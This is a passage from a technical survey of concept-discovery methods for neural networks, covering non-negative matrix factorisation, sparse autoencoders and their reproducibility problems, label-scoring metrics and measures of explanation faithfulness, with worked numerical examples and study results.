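Each row of *W* is a concept vector, and each row of *U* lists how much of each concept a patch contains. The researcher sets the number of concepts, and the algorithm looks for the *U* and *W* whose entries are all non-negative and that minimise the total squared error.

Suppose a layer has three units and the two rows of *W* are (1, 2, 0) for "ear" and (0, 1, 2) for "grass". Four patches could then factorise as follows:

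| Patch | Row of *A* | Row of *U* (ear, grass) |
|---|---|---|
| Ear | (2, 4, 0) | (2, 0) |
| Grass | (0, 1, 2) | (0, 1) |
| Ear on grass | (1, 3, 2) | (1, 1) |
| Ear on more grass | (1, 4, 4) | (1, 2) |

For the last patch, 1 × (1, 2, 0) + 2 × (0, 1, 2) = (1, 4, 4).

If negative numbers were allowed, other vectors would rebuild *A* just as well. For example, *W* could contain the sum of the two concepts, (1, 3, 2), and their difference, (1, 1, −2). The ear patch would be the sum plus the difference, and the grass patch would be half the sum minus half the difference, but neither vector would correspond to anything in the pictures. NMF tends to produce parts because, without negative numbers, nothing in the product can cancel, so each vector has to be something that patches contain in varying amounts. This example has only one exact solution with two concepts, apart from their order and scale,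 but real activations often allow several.

Zhang and colleagues compared NMF with clustering and with principal component analysis (PCA), which picks the directions of greatest variance and allows negative numbers. When they put the activations rebuilt by each method back into the network, PCA preserved the network's predictions best, NMF came close and clustering was worst. They then asked 157 people to match a highlighted part of an image to one of five concepts, each illustrated with example images, a task where guessing would be right 20% of the time.

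| Network and images | NMF | Clustering | PCA |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50, ImageNet | 74.4% | 66.3% | 37.8% |
| Inception V3, ImageNet | 62.6% | 44.8% | 40.0% |
| ResNet50, birds | 81.1% | 78.6% | 57.0% |

NMF beat PCA in every case, but its lead over clustering was statistically significant only for Inception V3.

### Splitting a concept into sub-concepts

*CRAFT* (Fel, Picard and colleagues, 2022) also used NMF but applied it to random crops of images. It selected images by the network's prediction, whether or not the prediction was correct, so that the concepts could help explain mistakes. In one case, a ResNet50 classified a photo of an astronaut on the Moon as a shovel. The two concepts that most influenced the prediction were dirt and ski trousers, which often appear in photos of people shovelling.

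Later layers tend to merge different things that indicate the same class, so a vector found there can be hard to interpret. CRAFT deals with this by splitting the concept at an earlier layer. It takes the 10% of crops with the largest values in that concept's column of *U*, records their activations at the earlier layer and factorises these activations. The rows of the new *W* are the sub-concepts.

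In a test, 73 volunteers judged whether a crop fitted better with the original concept's crops or with the sub-concept's. They chose the sub-concept about 75% of the time.

CRAFT can also help people predict what a network will do. Fel and colleagues trained people on examples of a network's decisions about huskies and wolves, then tested them on new images. By the last session, people who had seen CRAFT's explanations predicted the decisions with 95.5% accuracy, compared with 72.7% with ACE and 62.9% with no explanation. The benefit disappeared with two similar species of fox, where people scored 49.4% with CRAFT and 58.8% with no explanation.

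ICE and CRAFT use NMF, which needs non-negative activations. Vision transformers, a newer kind of image network, don't have these, so Kumar and Ahuja had to leave both methods out of a test on one in *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations*. Both methods also look for far fewer concepts than there are units, whereas superposition would require a method that can find more concepts than units.

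### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that learns to rebuild another network's activations from a large dictionary of directions, using only a few of them at a time. Its encoder turns an activation *a* into a list of values *z*, one for each dictionary entry, and its decoder turns the list back into an activation:

*z* = ReLU(*Ea* + *b*)

*â* = *Dz* + *c*

Training sets the matrices *E* and *D* and the constants *b* and *c*. Each column of *D* is a direction in activation space, and there are usually many more columns than units. The standard training loss for one activation is

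‖*a* − *â*‖² + λ Σ *z*ⱼ

The reconstruction term penalises differences between the original activation and the rebuilt one. The sparsity term penalises the sum of the values, which are never negative, and λ sets the balance between the two terms. The columns of *D* must have a fixed length, usually 1. Otherwise, training could lower the sparsity penalty by making the values smaller and the columns longer.

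The earlier example of superposition shows why the sparsity term matters. There, a layer with two units stores three features, A, B and C, on directions 120° apart. One possible dictionary contains those three directions. Another contains the same directions turned by 60°, which are (0.5, 0.87), (−1, 0) and (0.5, −0.87). Both can rebuild the activation perfectly when one feature is active:

| Active feature | Activation | Values with the features' directions | Values with the turned directions |
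|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 1 |
| B | (−0.5, 0.87) | 0, 1, 0 | 1, 1, 0 |
| C | (−0.5, −0.87) | 0, 0, 1 | 0, 1, 1 |

The reconstruction term is zero for both the features' own directions and the turned ones, but the sparsity term is λ for the features' own directions and 2λ for the turned ones, so training favours the features' own directions. This depends on the features seldom appearing together. When two are active at once, the encoder reads each at half strength, and the decoder then rebuilds only half of the activation.

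Many newer SAEs limit the number of active entries directly. A TopK SAE keeps the *k* largest values for each activation and sets the others to zero, while BatchTopK applies the limit across a batch of activations. JumpReLU learns a threshold for each entry. L0 is the average number of active entries.

Much of the interest in SAEs comes from early work on language models, which *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) reviews. Teams led by Bricken in 2023 and Huben in 2024 trained SAEs on small language models and found entries that responded to DNA sequences or legal terminology. In 2024, other teams scaled the method up to Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4, then among the leading models. Researchers have also released large public collections of SAEs, including Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope, in which some dictionaries have about a million entries.

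The early results left open whether an SAE recovers the features a network uses or only one convenient way of describing its activations.

### Splitting and absorption

A larger dictionary often has several specific entries where a smaller one has a single general entry. For example, "mathematics" may split into "algebra" and "geometry". In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) found an SAE with one entry for words starting with a lower-case "l" and another for those starting with a capital "L". They don't consider this splitting a serious problem, because people can still identify the pieces and combine them.

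Absorption is harder to notice. In one Gemma Scope dictionary, an entry seemed to detect words starting with "s", but it didn't respond to "short". The dictionary had a separate entry for "short", whose direction included some of the direction for "starts with s".

The sparsity term explains why. Suppose "starts with S" lies along (1, 0) and "short" along (0, 1), so the word "short" gives the activation (1, 1). With a separate entry for each feature, the SAE needs two values of 1, for a penalty of 2λ. With a combined entry along (0.71, 0.71), it needs a single value of 1.41, for a penalty of 1.41λ. The reconstruction is perfect either way. The general "starts with S" entry still activates on other words starting with "s" and fails only on "short".

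Chanin and colleagues confirmed that the language model used the absorbed information. Removing the "short" entry made the model much worse at naming the word's first letter. Removing only the part of the entry that did not lie along a linear probe for "starts with S" had no significant effect.

They found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones. It was more common in larger dictionaries and in those with fewer active entries. They probably undercounted it, because they included only cases where one entry clearly took over from the general one. Absorption also makes SAE entries risky as detectors. An entry may seem to detect deception in every example someone checks and still miss certain kinds.

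### Different seeds, different dictionaries

An SAE starts training from random weights set by a number called the seed. If the dictionary simply reflected the network's features, changing the seed should make little difference. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of TopK SAEs that differed only in the seed. They matched entries across each pair of SAEs and counted two entries as the same feature if their encoder weights and their decoder directions both had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

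Two SAEs trained on the same layer of Llama 3 8B with different random seeds, each with about 131,000 features, shared only 30% of them. For the much smaller Pythia 160M and SAEs with about 33,000 features, the figure was 42%. Even with nine seeds, about 35% of one SAE's features had no match in any of the others. Many of the unmatched features were easy to interpret, so a single run probably misses some meaningful ones.

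The overlap rose with longer training and fell with larger dictionaries or more active entries. SAEs with the standard sparsity penalty also overlapped more than TopK SAEs.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, offer a partial defence. They trained 96 TopK SAEs on one layer of GPT-2, a small language model from 2019. On average, an entry reappeared in about 75% of the other runs, but most entries reappeared either nearly always or almost never. The stable entries mattered far more. Removing a set of them damaged both the reconstruction and the model's predictions much more than removing four times as many unstable ones. (The team removed more of the unstable entries because they are active less often.)

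The unstable entries lay in a smaller part of the activation space that was similar from run to run, so they weren't simply noise. Their individual directions differed between runs, just as two maps can use different axes for the same plane. Many responded to word fragments or punctuation.

Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, found an important exception when they ranked entries by how much worse a language model predicted text with the entry set to zero. Across five models, an average of 43.5 to 48 of the top 50 entries had no match in another run, compared with 19 to 27 of 50 entries chosen at random.

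This doesn't necessarily contradict the GPT-2 study, because Gerasimov and colleagues removed random samples of entries, while the problem Delisle and Tan found involves only about 1% of entries. In the middle layers of these models, a few units take enormous values on certain tokens (words or pieces of words), so a single direction can account for more than 90% of the variance. A TopK SAE can represent that direction in many ways.

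Suppose the dominant direction is (1, 0) and the activation is (1.6, 0). The SAE could use one entry along (1, 0) with a value of 1.6, or two entries along (0.8, 0.6) and (0.8, −0.6) with a value of 1 each. Both reconstructions are perfect, because the sideways parts of the two entries cancel. Removing one of the two leaves the other's sideways part uncancelled, which harms the model. Each entry therefore looks very important, even though another run may have used a different pair.

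TopK training does not favour the single entry over the pair as long as the SAE stays within its limit of active entries. The standard sparsity penalty favours the single entry because its value is 1.6, while the pair's values add up to 2. When Delisle and Tan added this penalty to TopK training on GPT-2, the share of the top 50 entries that matched between runs rose from 6.4% to 94.9%. Sparsity and reconstruction error changed by less than 1%.

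Removing the dominant direction from the activations before training and adding it back after reconstruction raised the share of matching top entries in the affected models from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5%. In Qwen 2.5 7B, one of these models, it also reduced the reconstruction error outside the dominant direction by about a third.

Neither repair makes the whole dictionary reproducible. Between 44% and 68% of all entries matched across runs after the dominant direction was removed. Gerasimov and colleagues tried to improve the whole dictionary by pooling features from several runs, removing duplicates and starting a new SAE from the features that reappeared most often. After brief training, the new SAE reconstructed activations nearly as well as an ordinary SAE, and far more of its entries were stable. Other proposals include regularising the SAE's weights, as in *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders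 with Weight Regularization* (2026), and tying the directions to typical activations in the data.

A stable dictionary could still reflect the training method or the text more than the network, since every run shares both.

### SAEs on random networks

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on language models whose weights they had replaced with random numbers. These models had learned nothing, so their SAEs had no learned features to find. The team sampled 100 entries from each SAE, had a language model describe what activated each one, and tested how well the descriptions predicted the activations.

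In many settings, the scores for the random models were similar to those for the trained ones, especially among the larger models. Both were well above the scores for a control that gave each word a new random vector every time it appeared.

A random network can produce orderly activations because it processes a given word consistently. An entry that responds to a single rare word is easy to describe, whether or not the network has learned anything about the word. To check for this, the team measured how many different tokens activated each entry. In the trained models, entries responded to a wider range of tokens in later layers, as they would if they represented more abstract concepts. In the random models, they mostly kept responding to only one token or a few. The SAEs therefore found different things in trained and random models, but the usual scores largely failed to reflect the difference.

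Other studies found a clearer gap between trained and random models. Bricken and colleagues found that description scores distinguished trained one-layer models from random ones. Another group's SAEs extracted meaningful structure much better from trained chess-playing models than from random ones. Heap and colleagues suggest that language differs from chess because many of its meaningful units, such as unusual words, are already rare and easy to separate in the input.

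### Random directions in the dictionary

Korznikov and colleagues ran the opposite test, with a trained language model and partly random SAEs. In one version, they fixed the decoder's directions at random values and trained the rest. In a less restrictive version, each direction could change during training but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 to its random starting direction.

The gentler version performed almost as well as ordinary SAEs. In Gemma 2 2B, it explained 79% of the variance in the activations, compared with 85% for ordinary SAEs, and its descriptions were 88% accurate, compared with 90%. It was also about as good at editing facts in the model, such as changing the country the model gives for Paris without changing the language.

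These directions could change more than "random" suggests, because a similarity of 0.8 to the starting point allows a turn of 37°. The dictionary had 73,728 entries in a space of 2,304 dimensions, so the closest random starting point to any given direction would typically be about 85° away. After turning 37° towards that direction, the entry would have a similarity to it of about 0.67, just below the 0.7 that the seed studies count as a match.

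Fixed random directions are a stricter comparison, and the results were more mixed. The random directions explained only 58% of the variance and scored 0.57–0.62 on editing facts, compared with roughly 0.72–0.74 for trained SAEs. But in one setting, their best single entries detected labelled concepts as accurately as the trained SAE's (70% for both). With so many entries, some will match a concept by chance.

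The team also generated activations from 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions to check directly which features an SAE recovered. When all features were equally common, TopK found 99.9% of them, but BatchTopK found only 3, even though it explained about two-thirds of the variance. When some features were much rarer than others, TopK found 43% and the three other designs each found 7–9%, while all four explained about 71% of the variance.

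Good reconstruction is weak evidence that an SAE has found the right features. The share of variance explained can be even more misleading when a single direction dominates. Delisle and Tan's SAEs for Qwen 2.5 7B explained 99.96% of the total variance but left 33% of the variance outside the dominant direction unexplained. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of the tests, not as a verdict against SAEs.

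### SAEs against linear probes

If an SAE separates concepts well, its entries might make better detectors than a plain linear probe, particularly when data are poor. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as recognising happy tweets or front-page headlines. For each task, they picked the 16 or 128 SAE entries whose average values differed most between the two classes, and trained a logistic regression on them. They compared this with methods that used the model's activations directly, including logistic regression and small neural networks.

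The team tested whether SAE probes would help someone who already had the other methods. For each task, they chose the method that did best on validation data and measured its performance on separate test data. With plenty of balanced data, they chose SAE probes for 14 of the 113 tasks, but average performance was slightly lower than when SAE probes weren't an option.

SAE probes brought no average improvement when there were few training examples, sometimes only two, or when one class was much rarer than the other. They did worse on average than logistic regression when some training labels were wrong, and often did worse when the test examples were different from the training examples, for example in another language.

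This is a fair test of SAEs as detectors, but less so as discovery tools. A probe needs labels for the concept, and people turn to discovery methods when they don't know which concepts to label. Kantamneni and colleagues also used SAEs to find mistakes and misleading patterns in datasets, which is closer to discovery. The SAEs' readable entries helped, but simpler methods gave similar results. The team also cites a few successes by others, such as finding and removing a bias from a classifier, but each is a single case.

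### Choosing the number of vectors

For every method in this section, the researcher must choose how many vectors to look for, and there is rarely a natural choice. According to Kumar and Ahuja, earlier work set the number arbitrarily, at 10 for ICE and 25 for ACE and CRAFT. When they increased it, ICE and CRAFT accounted for an image classifier's outputs only slightly better, or worse. SAEs improved at first and then fluctuated.

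With an SAE, the researcher also chooses how many entries can be active at once. Chanin and colleagues found that this changes what an entry seems to mean. With few active, entries for first letters were usually right when they responded but missed many words. Allowing more to be active caught more of the right words but also produced responses to wrong ones. The best setting varied with the layer and the letter. For the probes in the 113-task study, allowing more active entries helped, while dictionary size made little difference.

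The size of the dictionary affects which rare features get an entry. Suppose each feature has a strength of 1 and its own perpendicular direction. Leaving out a feature active on 5% of inputs then adds 0.05 to the average squared error, 5,000 times as much as leaving out one active on one input in 100,000. An SAE with limited room will therefore drop the rare feature first, even if it is the one the researcher most wants to find. A larger dictionary has more room for rare features, but it may use the extra entries to split or absorb common ones instead. The network may still represent a concept that has no entry of its own.

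## Naming the vectors and checking that they account for the output

A discovery method produces vectors without names. Someone has to work out what each vector represents, and then check whether the named concepts account for the network's predictions. Both steps are needed because an accurately labeled vector may hardly affect the output, and a set of vectors can reproduce the output even if nobody understands what they represent.

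### From top examples to a label

To name a vector, a researcher usually:

1. runs many inputs through the network and collects the ones that activate the vector most, meaning those with the largest projections or, for an SAE entry, the largest values;
2. asks people or a language model what these inputs have in common, and turns the answer into a label;
3. tests whether the label predicts how strongly new inputs activate the vector.

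In 2023, Bills and colleagues automated the third step for language models. They gave a language model the label, had it predict the activations on a text, and compared its predictions with the real activations. But according to Oikarinen and colleagues, perhaps the most common test is to show people the inputs with the highest activations and ask whether the label fits them.

As the earlier example of the "pet" unit showed, that test can't detect a label that is too broad. Suppose a vector is active on 200 of 100,000 photos, all of dogs in snow. The label "dog" fits all of the top 20 photos. But the collection contains 1,000 photos of dogs, and 800 don't activate the vector.

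| Label | Photos that fit the label | Active photos that fit | Fitting photos that are active | Accuracy | Intersection over union |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 1,000 | 100% | 20% | 99.2% | 0.2 |
| Dog in snow | 200 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 1 |
| Husky in snow | 100 | 50% | 100% | 99.9% | 0.5 |

Accuracy is the share of all photos for which the label correctly predicts whether the vector is active. It is high for all three labels because nearly every photo shows no dog and doesn't activate the vector.

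Testing a label on new inputs chosen to challenge it can quickly show that it is wrong. *ConceptViz* (2025), which presents a tool for exploring SAE entries, describes a user looking for entries related to superheroes. One promising entry turned out to respond to entertainment franchises such as Harry Potter but not to traditional heroes such as Hercules.

People's confidence is a poor substitute for such tests. In Zhang and colleagues' matching test, people who saw PCA's concepts for a ResNet50 trained on ImageNet were right about half as often as those who saw NMF's. Yet the two groups were about equally confident (78.3% and 77.7%).

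Agreement between people is more informative, but everyone might agree on the same vague word for every concept. *ConEx* therefore uses two measures of similarity to check that people's one- or two-word descriptions are similar for the same concept but not for different concepts.

### The BERT illusion

*An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) gave an early warning that a neuron's top examples can depend on which texts are searched. The researchers compared the sentences that most activated one neuron in BERT's last layer, number 221, across different collections of text. In questions from Quora, the top sentences were about the meaning of songs. In Wikipedia passages, they were about events on particular dates, such as an air battle in 1940. In novels, they were about people taking out objects such as a business card or a walkie-talkie.

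The team then had annotators look for patterns in sets of ten sentences. The annotators knew which dataset the sentences came from, but not whether they were top sentences or random ones. Both annotators found a pattern in 80% of the sets for neurons, 82% of the sets for random directions and 14% of the randomly drawn sets. Across four datasets, neurons had an average of 2.5 distinct patterns each.

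Bolukbasi and colleagues identified three causes. The first is that each dataset occupies its own region of BERT's activation space. Suppose a direction is (1, 0). The top sentences in one dataset are about songs and lie near (3, 5), and those in another are about battles and lie near (3, −5). All of them have a projection of about 3 onto the direction, but the two groups are far apart and have little in common.

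The second cause is that BERT gives similar sentences similar activations, so the sentences at the far end of almost any direction tend to be about similar things. The third is that people see patterns that may not be there. The number of patterns found per direction ranged from 0.56 for one annotator to 1.6 for another.

Some directions in BERT do have a consistent meaning. The team sorted each dataset's sentences by a neuron's activation, divided them into five equal groups and counted how often common words appeared in each group. For 1.9% of neuron-word pairs, the word's frequency rose or fell steadily across the groups in all four datasets. Chance would produce a steady trend for 1.7% of pairs in a single dataset, and for almost none in all four. Reading the sentences with the highest activations is a poor way to find such directions, because any ten sentences can share several properties.

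The study covered single neurons and random directions, while much of today's labelling work concerns SAE entries. The team's main advice, to check a label on several datasets, applies to SAE entries too.

### Scores that miss a bad label

Oikarinen and colleagues check for labels that are too broad or too narrow with two tests, each of which alters a correct label. The Missing Labels Test removes the label from a random half of the inputs that have it. The Extra Labels Test adds the label to random other inputs until the number of inputs with it has doubled. The score should fall in both tests.

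They ran the checks on vision and language networks, and on simulated neurons that matched a concept perfectly. A score passed if, in every test, it fell by more than 0.001 (on a scale from 0 to 1) in over 90% of cases. The table shows how often some of the scores fell for the real networks.

| Score | With missing labels | With extra labels |
|---|---|---|
| Share of active inputs that fit the label | 98.7% | 0% |
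| Accuracy | 23.8% | 70.4% |
| AUC | 95.0% | 59.2% |
| Average activation with the concept minus average without | 59.8% | 99.3% |
| Correlation, half top and half random inputs | 87.8% | 60.3% |
| Correlation, uniformly sampled inputs | 99.4% | 99.9% |
| Intersection over union | 93.6% | 99.8% |

The last two passed, as did cosine similarity, the F1 score and the area under the precision-recall curve. The F1 score combines the share of active inputs that fit the label with the share of fitting inputs that are active. The area under the precision-recall curve summarizes the same two shares across all activation thresholds.

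Most failures happen because concepts are rare. For simulated neurons active on more than 10% of inputs, every score except the first detected the extra labels. For neurons that were active less often, the change in many scores shrank towards zero.

The difference between average activations shows why. Suppose the vector in the dog example has an activation of 1 on the 200 photos of dogs in snow and 0 on the rest, so the difference is 1. If half of the 200 photos lose their label, the average for the labelled photos stays at 1 and the average for the others rises to only 100/99,900, or about 0.001. The score therefore falls only to about 0.999.

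Sampling can also make a good score misleading. To save work, some researchers compute the correlation on a sample of half top inputs and half random ones. In the dog example, the correlation between the label "dog" and the activation is 0.45 over all the photos. But if the sample has 25 active photos and 25 random ones, there is an 82% chance that it includes none of the 800 inactive dog photos, in which case the correlation is 1.

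Oikarinen and colleagues also tested the scores on neurons with known meanings, such as those in a classifier's last layer, which each stand for a class. They measured how reliably each score ranked correct labels above incorrect ones, with 1 as a perfect result. Correlation did best, at 0.88, but dropped to 0.66 with the half-and-half sample.

### Predicting the output from the concepts

Even if every label is right, the concepts may leave out most of what determines the output. To check this, Kumar and Ahuja define faithfulness in terms of a surrogate, a function that predicts the network's output from the explanation alone. An explanation is completely faithful if its surrogate gives the same output as the network for every input. Otherwise, the difference between the two outputs measures how unfaithful the explanation is. The result therefore depends on which surrogate the researcher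 uses and which outputs they compare.

Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks*, proposed an early measure of this kind as part of a discovery method called ConceptSHAP. They project the activations onto the concept vectors and set small values to zero. A small trained network turns the results back into activations, which go through the rest of the original network. The completeness score is

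(accuracy from the concepts − chance) / (accuracy of the original network − chance)

where the accuracy from the concepts is the best that any such trained network could achieve. For a classifier of film reviews as positive or negative, four concepts had a completeness of 0.97. The original network's accuracy was 90% and chance was 50%, so the accuracy from the concepts was about 89%.

The completeness score applies to a set of concepts, which matters when the concepts predict the output only in combination. Suppose a network answers "yes" if exactly one of two independent concepts is present, and each is present half of the time. Knowing only one concept doesn't help predict the answer, so either concept alone has completeness 0, but the pair has completeness 1. ConceptSHAP measures a concept's importance by its Shapley value, which is the average amount it adds to completeness over all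 orders in which the concepts could be added. In this example, each concept gets 0.5.

Yeh and colleagues also checked that the film-review concepts affected predictions. The average predicted score for the test reviews was 0.516, where higher means more positive. Adding five phrases typical of the most negative concept to each review lowered the average to 0.103, while adding phrases from the most positive concept raised it to 0.678.

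Kumar and Ahuja's main objection is that the trained network in the middle can perform computations that no reader of the explanation could. In one of their tests, that network had about a million parameters. Completeness, like the accuracy of a probe with a large hidden layer, therefore indicates that the concepts contain enough information to predict the answer, but not that a person could see how. The score also ignores how important each concept is and the network's outputs for every class except the correct one.

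### Rebuilding the activations

ICE, the NMF method from the previous section, has a test that doesn't need another trained network. After putting the rebuilt activations back into the network, Zhang and colleagues measured how often the predicted class stayed the same and, for the correct class, the relative error in the score:

Σ |original score − rebuilt score| / Σ |original score|

Kumar and Ahuja object that this surrogate is also too complex, since it rebuilds the whole activation, which a reader never sees. Kůr, Kukučka and colleagues (2026) partly answer this objection in *A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees*. They prove that if the concepts rebuild the activation through a weighted sum and only a linear layer follows, each class score is the sum of the concepts' contributions plus a constant.

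In the earlier NMF example, the concept vectors are (1, 2, 0) for "ear" and (0, 1, 2) for "grass", and a patch with one part ear and two parts grass has the activation (1, 4, 4). Suppose the final layer computes the "dog" score as twice the first unit plus the second minus the third, which gives 2 + 4 − 4 = 2. Applying the same weights to the concept vectors gives an importance of 4 for "ear" and −1 for "grass". Multiplying each importance by the amount of that concept in the patch and adding the results gives the same score, 1 × 4 + 2 × (−1) = 2. ICE calculates its importances this way at the last layer, so a reader can add up the contributions without rebuilding the activation.

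Kůr and colleagues also prove that if the later layers enlarge any difference between two activations by at most a factor *L*, the error in the output is at most *L* times the error in the rebuilt activations. In the example, *L* is the length of the weight vector (2, 1, −1), about 2.45. In a ResNet-50, the actual error before the last layer was only about a quarter of this limit, because most of the rebuilding errors lay in directions that hardly affect the output. Good reconstruction guarantees similar outputs, though outputs can also be similar when reconstruction is poor. These guarantees would hold even if all the concepts' names were wrong.

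Kumar and Ahuja also object that ICE's test never uses the importances shown to the reader, and these proofs don't answer that objection. If the explanation gave "ear" an importance of 1 and "grass" an importance of 3, the rebuilt activation would still be (1, 4, 4) and the test would still show no error. But a reader who added up the contributions would get 1 × 1 + 2 × 3 = 7 instead of 2.

### Deleting concepts

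Deletion tests use the importances only to rank the concepts. Researchers remove the concepts one at a time, starting with the most important, and measure the drop in the network's performance. They take a steep drop as a sign that the explanation is faithful. Ghorbani and colleagues delete a concept by painting the matching parts of the image grey. For CRAFT, Fel and colleagues set the concept's value to zero, rebuild the activation and measure the change in the class score.

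Kumar and Ahuja object that nobody knows how to delete a concept cleanly. A grey patch has its own colour and edges, a value of zero may not mean that the concept is absent, and deletion can disturb other concepts. The altered image or activation may also be unlike anything in the network's training data, so the network's response may indicate little about how it handles normal inputs. For these reasons, they left deletion tests out of their comparison of measures. They rely mainly on earlier research into explanations that highlight pixels, and the severity of the problem probably depends on the deletion method.

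### A simpler surrogate

Kumar and Ahuja's own measure, Surrogate Faithfulness (SURF), uses the sum that a reader might do. For each class *i*, it predicts the score as

*ŷ*ᵢ = Σ αᵢₖ *p*ᵢₖ

where *p*ᵢₖ is the amount of concept *k* in the input and αᵢₖ is the concept's importance for the class. SURF compares these predictions with the network's outputs for all classes, in two ways:

- The score error is the average absolute difference between the predicted and actual class scores. It has no fixed scale, and an error on the predicted class can get lost among many others.
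- The probability error is half the sum of the absolute differences after both sets of scores are converted into probabilities. It runs from 0 to 1 and depends mostly on the likeliest classes.

To compare SURF with the older measures, Kumar and Ahuja made explanations that they already knew how to rank by faithfulness. They used a ResNet-50 that sorts photos into the categories of the Caltech-101 dataset. For the perfect explanation, they took the final layer's weights for each class, using the direction of each weight vector as the concept vector and its length as the importance. They then randomised the importances, and finally the vectors as well. The table gives the share of images for which the surrogate and the network chose the same class, with the probability error in brackets.

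| Explanation | ConceptSHAP's measure | ICE's measure | SURF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 9.0% (0.865) | 100% (0) | 100% (0) |
| Random importances | 9.0% (0.865) | 100% (0) | 97.5% (0.862) |
| Random importances and vectors | 97.6% (0.125) | 3.3% (0.882) | 1.3% (0.883) |

ICE's measure still gave a perfect result when the importances were random. ConceptSHAP's measure gave a much better result for random vectors than for perfect ones. The perfect vectors contain all the information needed to choose the class, so their 9.0% probably means that the trained network failed to learn to use it. SURF's results got worse at each step, as they should. Its 97.5% for random importances also shows why matching the top class isn't enough, since the probabilities were almost entirely wrong.

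The check favors SURF, because the perfect explanation is a linear sum and SURF's surrogate computes that sum. But ICE's measure fails to detect random importances regardless of this advantage.

### How faithful the discovery methods are

Kumar and Ahuja then used SURF to compare seven discovery methods, with five concepts per class. Of the three methods not yet covered here, CDISCO finds vectors with a singular value decomposition, which is related to PCA. MCD represents each concept by several directions instead of one, and HU-MCD is a version of MCD that first divides images into meaningful segments.

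| Method | Score error | Probability error | Same top class |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDISCO | 3.40 | 0.932 | 0.2% |
| ICE | 3.33 | 0.628 | 98.9% |
| ConceptSHAP | 3.28 | 0.882 | 6.3% |
| CRAFT | 3.19 | 0.878 | 90.6% |
| MCD | 2.60 | 0.426 | 99.4% |
| HU-MCD | 1.97 | 0.384 | 99.7% |
| SAE | 1.04 | 0.195 | 99.2% |

The SAE did best, but it still assigned almost a fifth of the probability to the wrong classes. In a network that estimates age from a photo of a face, the SAE's explanations differed from the network's estimate by 3.67 years on average, compared with 32.6 years for CDISCO. MCD matched 96.6% of predictions of facial attributes, compared with 81.9% for the SAE.

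Kumar and Ahuja think most methods did badly because they find separate vectors for each class, using only images of that class. The "dog" vectors may rebuild photos of dogs well but photos of cars badly, so the predicted "dog" score for a car is unreliable. MCD and HU-MCD also find separate concepts for each class, but they did better. Kumar and Ahuja attribute this to using several directions per concept, which lets the same number of concepts cover more of what the network computes.

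Some of the error may also come from how SURF uses the importances. CRAFT's importances come from a sensitivity analysis and are useful for ranking concepts, but multiplying them by the concept amounts is not guaranteed to give a class score. Still, the complaint that readers can't derive the prediction from such an explanation is fair.

The benchmark covers only the final layer, where the network computes a weighted sum. SURF doesn't apply to earlier layers, because the steps from them to the output are non-linear. So the results don't show how faithful these methods are in the middle of a network, where much of the work with SAEs is done.

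### Whether people benefit

Even a faithful explanation is of little use if people can't follow it. Ramaswamy and colleagues tested this with 125 people recruited online. Some saw a photo and a list of 8, 16 or 32 concepts and marked which ones were present. The explanation gave each concept a weight for each of four scene classes, and the interface calculated the class scores from these weights and the person's marks. Others saw ten example images for each class instead of concepts.

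| Explanation | Concepts recognised | Network's prediction identified | Median time per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 71.7% | 64.8% | 17.4 seconds |
| 16 concepts | 61.0% | 63.2% | 27.5 seconds |
| 32 concepts | 56.8% | 63.6% | 46.2 seconds |
| Examples | – | 60.0% | 11.6 seconds |

For the concept groups, the third column shows how often people's marks gave the network's prediction the highest score. The researchers used only photos for which correct marks would always give the right class, so every error came from people missing concepts or marking ones that weren't there. Individual results had standard deviations of 22 to 30 percentage points, and groups averaged about 31 people, so the 4.8-point lead of 8 concepts over examples could easily be due to chance.

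When participants could choose between more and fewer concepts, 82% preferred explanations with 8, 16 or 32, and only 6% preferred 64. Most participants had little experience with machine learning, and the team notes that developers looking for faults might accept longer explanations.

These explanations used labelled concepts, so the study provides little evidence about discovered vectors. The CRAFT study in the previous section was more encouraging, but its explanations helped only with huskies and wolves, not with foxes, so the benefit depends on the task.

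In *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*, Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2025) tested whether concepts help people make better decisions. They used concept bottleneck models, which first predict a list of concepts and then choose an answer from that list alone, so the step from concepts to answer is faithful by design. In one study, 12 doctors and trainees with expertise in dermatology judged photos of skin conditions with a model's help. In the other, 104 people, mostly university staff and students, played blackjack with a model that suggested moves.

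People with concept explanations agreed with the model more often, but their decisions were not significantly more accurate. Some trusted the model when they shouldn't have. Among participants who could change a concept's value and see how the model's answer changed, only 7 of the 12 experts and 23 of the 52 blackjack players did so. A more faithful explanation might therefore make people more willing to follow a model without helping them spot its mistakes.

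Studies with people are expensive, so some researchers use language models instead. The language model reads the explanations and then predicts another network's answers to new inputs. Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026), in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, found that language models can often make these predictions without using the explanations. They chose test inputs so that the network was right on half of them, so always predicting the correct answer would score 0.5. Given only a task description and the class names, the language model scored above 0.7 on several datasets, and adding explanations usually improved its score little.

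Hiding the class names removes that shortcut but creates another. Poché and colleagues made a deliberately useless explanation whose only concept for each class was the class's real name. From it, the language model could learn that "Class 0" meant "surgeon", for example, but not how the network recognises surgeons. This explanation scored higher than every real concept method they tested. They recommend including a baseline like this in future tests, along with more inputs that the network gets wrong, because knowing the right answer doesn't help with those.

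## Changing activations along a vector to test what it does

The most direct way to find out what a vector does is to change a network's activations along it as the network runs and observe how the output changes.

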